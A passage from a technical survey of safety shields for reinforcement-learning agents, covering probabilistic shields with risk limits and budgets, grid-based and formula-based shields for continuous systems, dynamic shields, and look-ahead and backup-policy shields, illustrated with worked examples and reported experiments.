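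A strongly permissive shield must leave both L and R unchanged, so it must allow the fatal action on the left and on the right. It therefore allows everything that LR does, and LR is unsafe. A shield with strong safety would have to stop LR on at least one side, which would also stop L or R.

A shield has access only to the current run. When the coin has landed left, the shield receives the same history and proposed action from L and LR, which differ only in what they would have done if it had landed right. Merging safe policies into one controller works for worst-case rules because those rules apply to each run separately. It can fail for a limit on probability, which applies to all possible runs together. For example, merging L with R produces LR.

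### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Computing the shield requires an assumption about the runs that did not happen, because there is no information about them. Heck and colleagues define one shield that is computed for the best case and another for the worst.

Let $V_{\min}(s)$ and $V_{\max}(s)$ be the smallest and largest probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$, over all policies. Let $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ and $Q_{\max}(s,d)$ be the same quantities after the agent makes choice $d$ in $s$. The *optimistic* shield adds up how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones:

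$$\text{risk so far}=\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1})-V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

The factor $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$, so a risky choice in an unlikely situation adds little to the sum. The shield allows a choice as long as the sum, including that choice, stays within $\nu-V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

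The *pessimistic* shield adds up how much safer the choices have been than the most dangerous ones:

$$\text{safety so far}=\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k)-Q_{\max}(s_k,d_{k+1})\big).$$

It permits only the safest actions until this sum reaches $V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu$. Heck and colleagues compare this shield to presuming the agent guilty until proven innocent, and the other shield to presuming it innocent until proven guilty.

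In the four-step chain, the optimistic shield allows B at the start, which adds a risk of 0.1 and uses up the allowance. A second use would add $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield counts the largest possible risk, which is 0.344 at the start, and the agent must reduce this to 0.1 before it may use B. Each use of A removes one opportunity to use B, so after three uses of A the largest possible risk is 0.1 and the shield allows B at the last step.

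| Shield | When an agent that always tries B may use it | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case shield | Never | 0 |
| $\delta$-shield, for any $\delta>0$ | Never | 0 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.1 | At every step | 0.34 |
| Optimistic shield | At the first step only | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic shield | At the last step only | 0.1 |

The optimistic shield keeps to the limit here because only one branch of the chain survives, so the current run contains all the risk the agent has taken. The coin toss has two branches. A fatal action on either the left or the right branch adds 0.5 to the sum, which the limit permits, so the optimistic shield allows LR. The pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action on both branches, so it also blocks L and R.

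In general, the optimistic shield is strongly permissive, and the pessimistic shield is strongly safe. The optimistic shield also has a weaker form of safety, since what it allows on any single run matches what some safe policy would do. The pessimistic shield has a weaker form of permissiveness, since it interferes only if the choices so far match those of some unsafe policy. Both take little computation to run because the program needs to keep only a running total.

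### Building a saturated shield from experience

The pessimistic shield is more cautious than it needs to be. In the coin toss, a shield could safely allow the fatal action on the left as long as it always blocks the one on the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. There are usually many such shields. In the coin toss, one allows the fatal action only on the left, another only on the right, and others allow it with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right.

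Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one outright. (For environments with loops, the proof even relies on the axiom of choice, because there are infinitely many histories to decide about.) They approach it step by step instead. The construction begins with a shield that permits only the safest actions and then goes through a log of situations and choices from earlier runs:

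1. Add the next choice in the log to those the shield allows, for that exact history.
2. Compute the highest risk that any agent could reach with the enlarged set of allowed choices.
3. Keep the addition if this risk is at most $\nu$, and discard it otherwise.

Every intermediate shield is safe, and the sequence converges towards a saturated shield. The order of the log matters because adding a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a valuable one later.

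Unlike this offline construction, the online version needs no log in advance. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, checks it after the episode, and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe, even though each updated shield is safe on its own. In the coin toss example, the shield would allow the fatal action on the left if the coin landed left and the one on the right if it landed right, so the agent could choose a fatal action either way.

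Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the slippery corridor, two drone grids and a power-management task, with three limits for each. A greedy agent maximised reward, a timid agent had learned to prefer safe choices, and a random agent picked every available action equally often. Each cell below gives the resulting risk and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task, agent and limit | Risk without shield | Worst-case shield | Additive $\delta$-shield | Online | Offline | Offline, without memory |
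|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 13×8, greedy, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% | 0.054, 24% |
| Drone 21×15, greedy, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% | 0, 16% |
| Power management, greedy, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% | 0.044, 84% |
| Drone 13×8, random, 0.2 | 0.962 | 0, 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0, 72% | 0, 72% | 0.027, 81% |

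The additive $\delta$-shield was unpredictable. In two of these rows it did nothing and the agent exceeded the limit, but in the other two it kept the risk low and allowed more actions than any other shield. The online and offline shields always stayed within the limit, and across all the experiments they were usually the most permissive shields that did. For the greedy drone on the smaller grid, the offline shield used the whole risk allowance and let through three times as many actions as the worst-case shield.

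The random agent did not benefit from them, perhaps because it rarely repeats a history, so permission for one exact history seldom applies again. The version without memory decides by the current state alone, so each permission applies more widely. It helped the random agent but was much stricter with the greedy drones. Of the other new shields, the pessimistic one allowed little more than the worst-case shield did, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive $\delta$-shield.

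In most cases, the offline shields were close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. The slowest online shield answered about 700 queries a second on one processor core, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. However, the largest model had only 87,000 states, and the method requires the full transition probabilities.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

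The impossibility theorem applies to shields whose only information about the agent's plans comes from the current run. A shield can avoid the problem by requiring the agent to declare how it will divide the risk among the possible outcomes. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents such a shield, which keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a limit $p$ during and after training.

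Hamel-De le Court and colleagues first compute, for every state, an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the minimal probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The usual procedure repeats the dynamic program for more and more steps and approaches this probability from below. If it stops early, it underestimates the risk, and the shield might let the agent enter a state from which it can no longer keep to the limit. Their method therefore uses interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

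The shield then adds a number $q$ to the state, the risk that the agent may still take. It starts at $p$. With each action $a$, the agent also has to name a budget $q(s')$ for every state $s'$ that could come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,q(s')\le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The budget cannot grow on average, and each state must receive a budget at least as large as the unavoidable risk there. The agent can still use an action that would exceed the budget on its own by choosing randomly between it and a safer one, because the first condition applies to the average over the agent's choices.

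The safety proof follows from these two conditions. An unsafe state has $\beta=1$, so every run that reaches one has a budget of 1 there. The average budget starts at $p$ and never rises. The share of runs that end in an unsafe state is therefore at most $p$, whatever the agent has learned so far.

In the four-step chain with $p=0.1$, using B requires $0.1\times1+0.9\,q'\le0.1$, where $q'$ is the budget after a lucky outcome. This forces $q'=0$, so the agent cannot use B again. A limit of 0.2 leaves $q'\approx0.11$, which is enough for a second use, with a total risk of 0.19, but not a third. In the coin toss with a limit of 0.5, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. It can therefore follow L or R, but not LR.

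Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that with exact values of $\beta$, the best policy in the extended environment earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. With approximate values, the reward approaches this optimum as the bound tightens, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below $p$. An agent trained outside the extended environment cannot simply use this shield, because the agent must learn to choose budgets as well as actions.

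Agents were trained with proximal policy optimization on grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The safety model for Pac-Man left out the coins and still had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. On all the other grid worlds, they reached the maximum reward of 1 or came very close.

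The comparison included two common methods that train an agent under a safety constraint, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization. Both appeared to learn the constraint, but neither maximised the reward in every task. The shielded agents usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones. The gap was large only in a grid with lava, where the unshielded agent immediately took the direct route past the lava and the shielded agent had to find a safer one. Some delay is also expected because the budget enlarges the state and the set of actions.

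Like every shield in this section, this shield is only as reliable as its transition probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities while the agent explores, instead of assuming they are known.

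## Written specifications for continuous systems and changing requirements

The tank's shield divides the continuous water level into 100 bands. This works because the level is the only continuous quantity. A shield for a car following another must track the distance between them and both speeds, and a game with a state for every combination of bands soon becomes very large. Designers can build the large game anyway, or describe the safe actions with formulas instead of a table.

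### Dividing the state space into cells

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, build the finite game from a grid. In their main example, an agent keeps a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. Every 0.1 seconds it can hit the ball or leave it alone, but a hit only works if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce, and it is "dead" once it lies almost motionless on the ground. The state consists of the ball's height and velocity. The construction has four steps:

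1. Divide the plane of heights and velocities into square cells, and mark every cell that contains an unsafe state.
2. For each cell and action, find all the cells that the ball could be in 0.1 seconds later.
3. Solve the safety game on the cells, with the environment choosing among the reachable ones.
4. During use, look up the cell that contains the current state and allow only that cell's safe actions.

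A shield that is safe on the cells is also safe for the real ball if step 2 finds every reachable cell. Finding the reachable cells exactly can take doubly exponential time even for the ball, and the problem is undecidable for systems whose equations contain trigonometric functions.

One solution is to overestimate the possible successor states. The program JuliaReach computes a region certain to contain all of them, so the shield is safe by construction but may block more actions than necessary. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and record where it lands, assuming the worst-case loss of speed at each bounce. This is much faster but can miss a reachable cell.

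| Cell width | How step 2 works | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 2 points per cell | 1 min 50 s | Violation found in testing |
| 0.02 | 4 × 4 points per cell | 2 min 14 s | No violation found |
| 0.01 | 4 × 4 points per cell | 19 min | No violation found |
| 0.01 | 16 × 16 points per cell | 57 min | No violation found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, coarse time step | 24 h 30 min | No shield found |
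| 0.01 | JuliaReach, fine time step | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

Brorholt and colleagues tested each sampled shield by letting an agent act at random under it for a million episodes. They chose a random agent because a trained one might rarely try anything dangerous. The test provides strong statistical evidence, but a random agent does not search for gaps in the shield as an adversary would. On the coarsest grid for a voltage converter, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield, but sampling three or four showed that none is possible on that grid. Sampling two points had produced a shield only because the simulations missed some transitions, yet that shield also passed the test.

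The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the ball, which has two dimensions, halving the cell width raised the count from 900,000 to 3.6 million. In a three-dimensional cruise-control task, it raised the count from about 190,000 to 1.5 million, the expected factor of eight. A six-dimensional system with 100 intervals per dimension would have $10^{12}$ cells, and four sample points per dimension would require $4^6=4096$ simulations for every cell and action.

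The user has to supply a simulator, the set of safe states and the cell width. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool that automates the construction, accepts a different width for each dimension, so a user can choose narrower cells in the dimensions where precision matters. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) changes the coordinates before drawing the grid. An object circling a point cuts across square cells at every angle, but in polar coordinates it moves along a single row. In three case studies, transformations shrank the grid significantly, often by several orders of magnitude.

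Real-valued actions also need a grid, usually a finite set of evenly spaced values that the agent chooses from. Corsi and colleagues, for example, give a robot five speeds and 17 steering rates.

### Rules that compare numbers

Temporal logic as used for the tank combines statements that are simply true or false, such as "open". Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, allow comparisons between numbers in their place, so the user does not have to divide the values into bands by hand. ("LTL" is linear temporal logic, and a "theory" here is a set of rules for reasoning about a kind of data, such as integer arithmetic.) In their example, the environment picks an integer $x$ at each step and the agent answers with an integer $y$ under the rules

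$$G\big((x<10)\rightarrow X(y>9)\big)\;\wedge\;G\big((x\ge 10)\rightarrow (y\le x)\big).$$

If an input is below 10, the next answer must be above 9. If the input is at least 10, the answer must not exceed the input.

The method first replaces the three comparisons $x<10$, $y>9$ and $y\le x$ with true-or-false variables. These variables are not independent. If $x$ is below 10, for instance, $y$ cannot be both above 9 and at most $x$. A solver therefore works out which combinations the agent can produce for each $x$. In the example, the infinitely many inputs fall into three classes:

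- For $x\ge10$, the agent can make either or both of the comparisons $y>9$ and $y\le x$ true, but it cannot make both false.
- For $x=9$, it can make exactly one of them true.
- For $x\le8$, it can make one of them true or neither, since a number such as 9 is greater than $x$ but not above 9.

An ordinary synthesis program then solves the resulting finite game. During use, the shield determines the class of $x$ and checks whether the winning region permits the agent's combination of true and false comparisons. If not, the shield picks a permitted combination, and a solver finds a number that fits it.

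Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four answers obey the rules. The fifth answer must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer that satisfies both rules.

Often several numbers are acceptable, and the solver can return the one closest to the agent's proposal. On 13 specifications from earlier work by Wu and colleagues (2019), finding a replacement took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for the older method. Requesting the closest number raised the average to about 0.17 milliseconds.

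Two shortcuts speed up the construction, but they make the shield stricter. The synthesis program can compute a single winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. The shield then rejects any answer that makes a different set of comparisons true than the strategy chose, even if the answer is harmless. The solver can also skip classes that leave the agent more freedom than another class does. In the example, it could treat inputs of 8 or less as if they were 9. The shield would remain safe, but it could replace a harmless answer of 2 to the input 0.

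The user writes the rules, and any facts about the environment that the shield needs, as formulas. The arithmetic in them must be simple enough for a solver to decide certain formulas with "for all" and "there exists". Rodríguez and colleagues list linear arithmetic and some nonlinear arithmetic as suitable.

### When no shield exists

A specification is unrealisable if the environment can force a violation from every state, which leaves the winning region empty. The integer example becomes unrealisable if the second rule requires $y<x$ instead of $y\le x$. If the environment plays 5 and then 10, the agent needs an integer above 9 and below 10. With real numbers, the same rules would be realisable, since the agent could always answer 9.5.

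Rodríguez and colleagues prove that their translation into true-or-false variables preserves realisability. So if synthesis fails, the problem is in the original rules, and the designer has to weaken one or add an assumption about the environment. In the example, it would be enough to assume that an input below 10 is never followed by an input of exactly 10.

A failure to find a shield on a grid is harder to interpret, because a coarse grid or an overestimate of the reachable cells can also leave the winning region empty. Using JuliaReach with a cell width of 0.02 did not establish that the ball had a safe strategy, but using a width of 0.01 did. A designer who gets no shield from a grid therefore has to decide whether to change the rules or use smaller cells, which require more computation.

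### Proving a formula for the safe actions

The approach that Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018 needs no grid. An expert writes a formula for the safe actions and proves it correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* explains the method with a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$. In each control cycle, which lasts at most $T$ seconds, it either brakes at rate $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$. The shield always allows braking, and it allows acceleration only if

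$$x+vT+\frac{AT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e.$$

The second and third terms give the distance the train covers while accelerating for $T$ seconds. The last term is the distance it needs to stop from its new speed. With $A=B=1$ metre per second squared, $T=1$ second and a speed of 20 metres per second, acceleration requires 241 metres of free track. Braking immediately would stop the train in 200 metres, so between 200 and 241 metres before $e$ the shield permits only braking.

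The proof uses an invariant, here $x+v^2/2B\le e$, which means that the train can still stop without passing $e$. The expert has to show that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies $x\le e$, and that every permitted action preserves it. Braking preserves it because the distance travelled equals the reduction in stopping distance. Acceleration preserves it because the shield first checks the position and speed the train would have at the end of the cycle. By induction, the train never passes $e$.

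During use, the shield only has to evaluate one inequality. The proof covers all positive values of $A$, $B$ and $T$, so it still holds for a train with weaker brakes once the new values are substituted, whereas a grid-based shield would have to be recomputed.

The main drawback is the work required of an expert, who has to write the equations of motion, the formula for the safe actions, the invariant and a fallback action such as full braking. The prover KeYmaera X can prove many of the resulting obligations automatically. These obligations are decidable if the model has no unknown functions and its equations of motion have polynomial solutions, as the train's do. For other models, the expert may have to guide the proof by hand.

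An overly cautious model, like a coarse abstraction, makes the shield block safe actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* addresses this by proving a formula that contains bounds on unknown quantities. Suppose a command $u$ produces an acceleration of $\theta u+\varphi$, with $\theta$ and $\varphi$ unknown. The shield then relies only on the braking rate $\underline{\theta}B-\bar{\varphi}$, where $\underline{\theta}$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar{\varphi}$ is an upper bound on $\varphi$.

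If $B=1$ and the bounds start at 0.8 and 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.7, and a train at 20 metres per second needs 286 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.02, the distance falls to 215 metres. The expert also has to prove that tighter bounds can only make the invariant more permissive, so that safe states remain safe.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The shield starts with a total budget for such errors, typically around $10^{-6}$, and subtracts the error probability of every update. Once the budget runs out, the shield keeps working with its latest bounds. The probability of ever violating the rules is at most the initial budget if the environment fits the model.

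The agent can learn when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it cannot base these decisions on the measured values. Otherwise it could measure the same quantity many times and keep only the most favourable result. The shield also prevents it from reusing a measurement in a later control cycle.

The method also covers unknown functions, such as a track's slope, which varies with position. The expert specifies how quickly the slope's effect on acceleration can change, say by at most $k$ per metre. A measurement at one point then bounds the effect at every other point, and the bound loosens by $k$ for each metre of distance. Averaging more measurements reduces the noise but includes more distant ones, and the agent can learn to balance noise against distance.

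### Shielding only where the network can fail

A shield with many numerical rules can take far longer to evaluate than the agent's network takes to choose an action. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of this in Particle World, where an agent moves through a two-dimensional area to a target without hitting obstacles. The researchers trained more than 250 agents and selected the five best. Checking every action with a shield built with Rodríguez and colleagues' method multiplied the computing time per episode by 31 to 40, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

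The five agents had no collisions in 100 random trials. However, a verification program found inputs for which each of them would collide, so removing the shield entirely was not an option. Corsi and colleagues therefore search for the regions of the input space where the network is provably safe, and switch the shield off there:

1. A sampling program repeatedly splits the input space and labels each region as probably safe or unsafe.
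2. The verifier Marabou checks the probably safe regions. If it finds a dangerous input in one of them, that region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. This may add some safe inputs, which only means that the shield runs more often than necessary.
4. A solver can compress the description of these regions into a shorter logical formula.
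5. During use, the agent calls the shield only when its input lies in an unsafe region.

In the experiments, checking the compressed formula was slightly slower than checking the list of regions, so the final system omitted the fourth step. Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors, while the sampling step took four to eight minutes. Synthesizing the shield took less than three seconds.

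The agents in Particle World then called the shield in 29% to 45% of steps, and computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the network alone. In a second task, in which a robot navigated without a map, computing time fell from about 4.5 times that of the network alone to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification for this task to save time, so the unshielded regions are only probably safe.

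The absolute factors are large partly because the test loaded the shield with 1,000 formulas. The relative saving, which ranged from 20% to 71% across both tasks, is more informative. This approach is less general than an ordinary shield, which protects any agent. Its safe regions are verified for one particular network, and further training would invalidate the verification.

### Requirements that change during operation

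The methods described so far use rules that are fixed before the agent starts. But a robot exploring unknown territory discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a new rule. Computing a new shield at every step causes delays, and preparing one in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible. A field of view of 20 × 20 cells, each of which may contain an obstacle, has $2^{400}$ possible arrangements.

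In their 2025 paper on dynamic shielding, Corsi and colleagues write the requirements as a parametric specification, a list of basic rules of which any subset may apply at a given time. For the robot, each rule forbids one cell. Before use, their program computes one shield per rule, which makes 400 shields instead of one for each of the $2^{400}$ possible subsets. During use, it combines the shields for the rules that currently apply.

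The combined shield first allows only the actions that all of these shields allow, but this can leave the robot with no allowed action. Suppose the robot is moving too fast to stop and can only swerve left or right. The shield for an obstacle on the left allows only a swerve to the right, and the shield for an obstacle on the right allows only a swerve to the left. If both obstacles are present, the combined shield allows neither. The program therefore removes such dead ends, along with every action that could lead to them, and repeats this until no new ones appear.

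The result is as permissive as a shield computed from scratch on the same grid. Any controller that satisfies all the rules satisfies each one separately, so the most permissive shield for each rule allows all of that controller's actions. The update is faster because the program doesn't have to examine the many transitions that the individual shields have already excluded.

The experiments used a simulated vehicle with a position and a heading, and three grids. The preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Across 70 random navigation problems per grid, average update times ranged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Updating the shield was almost always faster than recomputing it, and up to five times faster on the finest grid. However, the vehicle model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so updates that take seconds are too slow to keep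 pace with it.

Switching between shields creates another risk, because an action that is safe under the current rules may lead to a state from which the next set of rules cannot be satisfied. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the field of view as an obstacle, so each shield keeps the robot inside an area it has already observed. If the new shield has no safe action at the robot's position, the robot continues to use the old one, which remains valid as long as the obstacles do not move. The guarantee does not cover moving obstacles such as pedestrians or other vehicles. In some simulations, the robot got stuck.

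## Simulating actions in a known model

The shields described so far require calculations over every state of a model, including states the agent will never visit. With an accurate simulator, a shield can instead simulate what follows an action when the agent proposes it. This only has to cover the current state and its near future, so it works in environments with far too many states to list in a table.

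Choosing how far ahead to simulate is difficult because an accident can become unavoidable many steps before it happens, and the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. One approach simulates every continuation up to a fixed number of steps. Another simulates a single continuation, in which a backup policy brings the agent to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

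Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a wall 16 metres away. In each half-second step it can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s², and the agent wants to accelerate. If the car brakes immediately, it stops in $10^2/(2\times5)=10$ metres, before reaching the wall. The table shows what happens if it accelerates for one step and then keeps braking. No other sequence of actions after that first step would stop it in a shorter distance.

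| Step | Action | Total distance | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerate | 5.25 m | 11 m/s |
| 2 | Brake | 10.125 m | 8.5 m/s |
| 3 | Brake | 13.75 m | 6 m/s |
| 4 | Brake | 16.125 m | 3.5 m/s |

A shield with a horizon of up to three steps finds a continuation without a collision, so it permits the agent to accelerate. With a horizon of four steps, it forbids acceleration because the car would then pass 16 metres even under full braking.

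If the three-step shield lets the car accelerate, the car is 10.75 metres from the wall half a second later and moving at 11 m/s. Three steps of braking would now cover 10.875 metres, so no action passes the test. Even if the car brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 3.7 m/s.

Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, applied this kind of look-ahead to agents that play Atari games. An abstraction is hard to construct because the rules by which a game's memory changes are hidden inside the emulator, but a program can copy the emulator's state and run it forward. Their shield allows an action if at least one sequence of $H$ steps that begins with it stays safe. Otherwise, the shield tries the agent's other actions in order of preference. If every action fails, it executes the agent's original choice, so it offers no protection once an accident within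 $H$ steps has become unavoidable.

With $n$ actions and a horizon of $H$ steps, there are up to $n^H$ sequences to try. An Atari game has 18 actions, so five steps give about 1.9 million sequences. The shield usually needs to try far fewer, because it first simulates the agent's own policy and searches for alternatives only if that policy leads to a violation. It also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next. The measured computation still grew exponentially with the horizon.

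Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games. A program detected violations from the life counter, the score or the colours of certain pixels. They first tested seven trained agents without a shield, starting each game in 30 slightly different ways. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule were free of violations in all 30 runs, and 24 of the rules were broken by all seven agents. Some of these rules are simple. In Assault, the player's gun overheats after too many shots in a row, and the player loses a life. Holding fire for a moment prevents this, but all seven agents let the gun overheat.

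Giacobbe and Kroening call a rule like this *shallow*, which means that a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames before any violation. They added a shield with a five-step horizon to two of the agents, a deep Q-network and IQN (a later method that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards). Without further training, both agents obeyed all the shallow rules in every run. The shield also removed the remaining violations of some harder rules that the agents had already obeyed in most runs.

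Looking five steps ahead did not help with most other rules. The deep Q-network broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, both with and without the shield, and IQN broke 21. The rule that the player in Bowling must hit at least one pin, for example, needs a much longer horizon, because a miss occurs hundreds of frames after the throw that caused it. Searching $18^H$ sequences is infeasible at that length, and a shorter search ends before the ball reaches the pins.

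These results also come from an ideal case in which the shield's simulations exactly matched what happened next, because only the start of each game varied and everything after that was deterministic. Atari researchers often make the games less predictable by repeating some of the agent's actions at random. The shield would then have to consider several possible outcomes for each action.

### Computing risks between decisions

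Some agents have time for longer calculations because they don't make a decision at every step. A service robot that has entered a corridor, for instance, has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, use this time to compute the shield for the next junction. Their method covers environments with other moving agents, such as transport robots in a factory, and requires a model that gives the probability of each route these agents might choose. The calculation has four steps:

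1. When the robot enters a corridor, the program builds a small Markov decision process of the near future. It contains all positions that the other agents could reach before the robot arrives at the next junction, and everything that could happen in the $h$ moves after that.
2. For each corridor the robot could take next, the program computes the minimal reachability probability of a collision, using only this small model.
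3. The shield applies the relative threshold of the $\delta$-shield to these risks.
4. If another agent chooses its route in the meantime and enough time remains, the program repeats the calculation from the new situation.

The fourth step matters because the initial risks are averages over everything the other agents might do. Suppose a transport robot has a 30% chance of turning into a narrow corridor, where a collision would be certain. The corridor first gets a risk of 0.3, which changes to either 0 or 1 once the transport robot has chosen. Corridors whose initial risk is 0 need no update, since they are safe whatever the other agents do.

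Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and has to eat five apples. A snake that runs into the other one loses. They timed 200 shield computations for each horizon from 10 to 29.

| Horizon | Time per computation |
|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 second in every case |
| 20 | Under 1 second on average, about 3 seconds at worst |
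| Close to 30 | More than 10 seconds on average, minutes at worst |

A snake can't wait at a crossing, so the horizon must be short enough for the slowest computation to finish before the snake arrives. In a factory, where a single task may take minutes, Könighofer and colleagues consider a horizon of almost 30 feasible.

By comparison, the Pac-Man shield of Jansen and colleagues reportedly took hours to compute in advance for a map of similar size. Online shielding avoids this lengthy computation because it examines only situations that arise. The number of possible game states grows exponentially with the length of the snakes, yet snakes of length 15 took only slightly longer to handle than snakes of length 10.

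With a horizon of 15, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games, against 54% for an agent without a shield. But the learner's only input feature was the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded agent had no information from which to learn to avoid the other snake. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much a shield would help a stronger learner.

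### Backup policies

The car example needs a horizon of six steps to be sure of catching every collision. If the car accelerates for one step, it needs up to five more to come to a halt, and once it stands still nothing further can go wrong. But there is no need to search all $2^6=64$ sequences of accelerating and braking. The shield can simulate the single sequence in which the car accelerates once and then brakes to a stop:

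$$5.25+\frac{11^2}{2\times5}=5.25+12.1=17.35>16.$$

If the simulation shows that accelerating would make the car hit the wall, the shield brakes instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) turned this idea into a general method. The method assumes deterministic dynamics, an exact model of them, and accurate information about obstacle positions.

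The method requires a backup policy and a set of *invariant* states, in which the backup policy keeps the agent safe forever. For the car, the backup policy is braking and the invariant states are those in which it stands still in front of the wall. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy leads from it to an invariant state within $N$ steps without passing through an unsafe state. At each step, the shield does the following:

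1. It simulates the agent's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy.
3. If the simulation reaches an invariant state, the shield executes the agent's action.
4. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state first, or runs for $N$ steps without reaching an invariant state, the shield executes the backup policy's action instead.

The amount of computation grows linearly with $N$. The designer can also set a time limit and treat an unfinished simulation as a failure, which is always safe.

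The safety proof shows by induction that the agent never leaves the set of recoverable states. The agent starts in this set because Bastani requires it to begin in an invariant state. Each step from a recoverable state then leads to another recoverable state. If the shield executes the agent's action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If the shield executes the backup action, the agent takes the first step of a successful recovery, and the remaining steps form a successful recovery from the next state. Every recoverable state is safe, so the agent stays safe forever, even though each simulation covers at most $N+1$ steps.

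The shield returns control to the agent as soon as possible. After half a second of braking, the car is 11.625 metres from the wall and moving at 7.5 m/s. If it now accelerates for one step, it covers 4 metres, reaches 8.5 m/s and then needs 7.225 metres to stop. The total of 11.225 metres is less than the distance to the wall, so the shield lets the agent accelerate again.

In the previous section, a theorem prover verified a condition for the train that also compares stopping distance with free track. Bastani's shield finds the stopping point by simulation, so nobody has to derive a formula for it. Because the simulation includes whatever obstacles are currently present, a new room or street doesn't require a new shield.

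Look-ahead can allow unsafe actions, while the backup test can forbid safe ones. An action is safe if it leads into the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Every recoverable state is in this region because the backup policy can keep the agent safe from there, but some states in the region are not recoverable. For example, if the car could also steer around the wall, accelerating might be harmless, but a shield whose backup policy only brakes would still forbid it. Look-ahead accepts every action that leads into the winning region, but also some that lead out of it, such as accelerating when the horizon is three steps. A longer horizon makes look-ahead stricter, and a better backup policy makes the backup test more permissive.

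### Constructing the backup policy

Not every robot has a backup policy as obvious as braking is for a car. A running robot, for example, falls over if it locks its joints. Bastani therefore divides the backup policy into two parts. A *recovery policy* tries to bring the robot to an equilibrium, a state in which it can remain at rest, such as standing upright for a walking robot or hovering for a drone. An *equilibrium policy* then keeps it there.

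The recovery policy needs no safety proof and can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. To train it, Bastani lets the main agent run for a random number of steps, then rewards the recovery policy for reaching an equilibrium from the state the agent has reached. If the recovery policy is poor, more simulations fail and the shield intervenes more often, but the agent remains safe.

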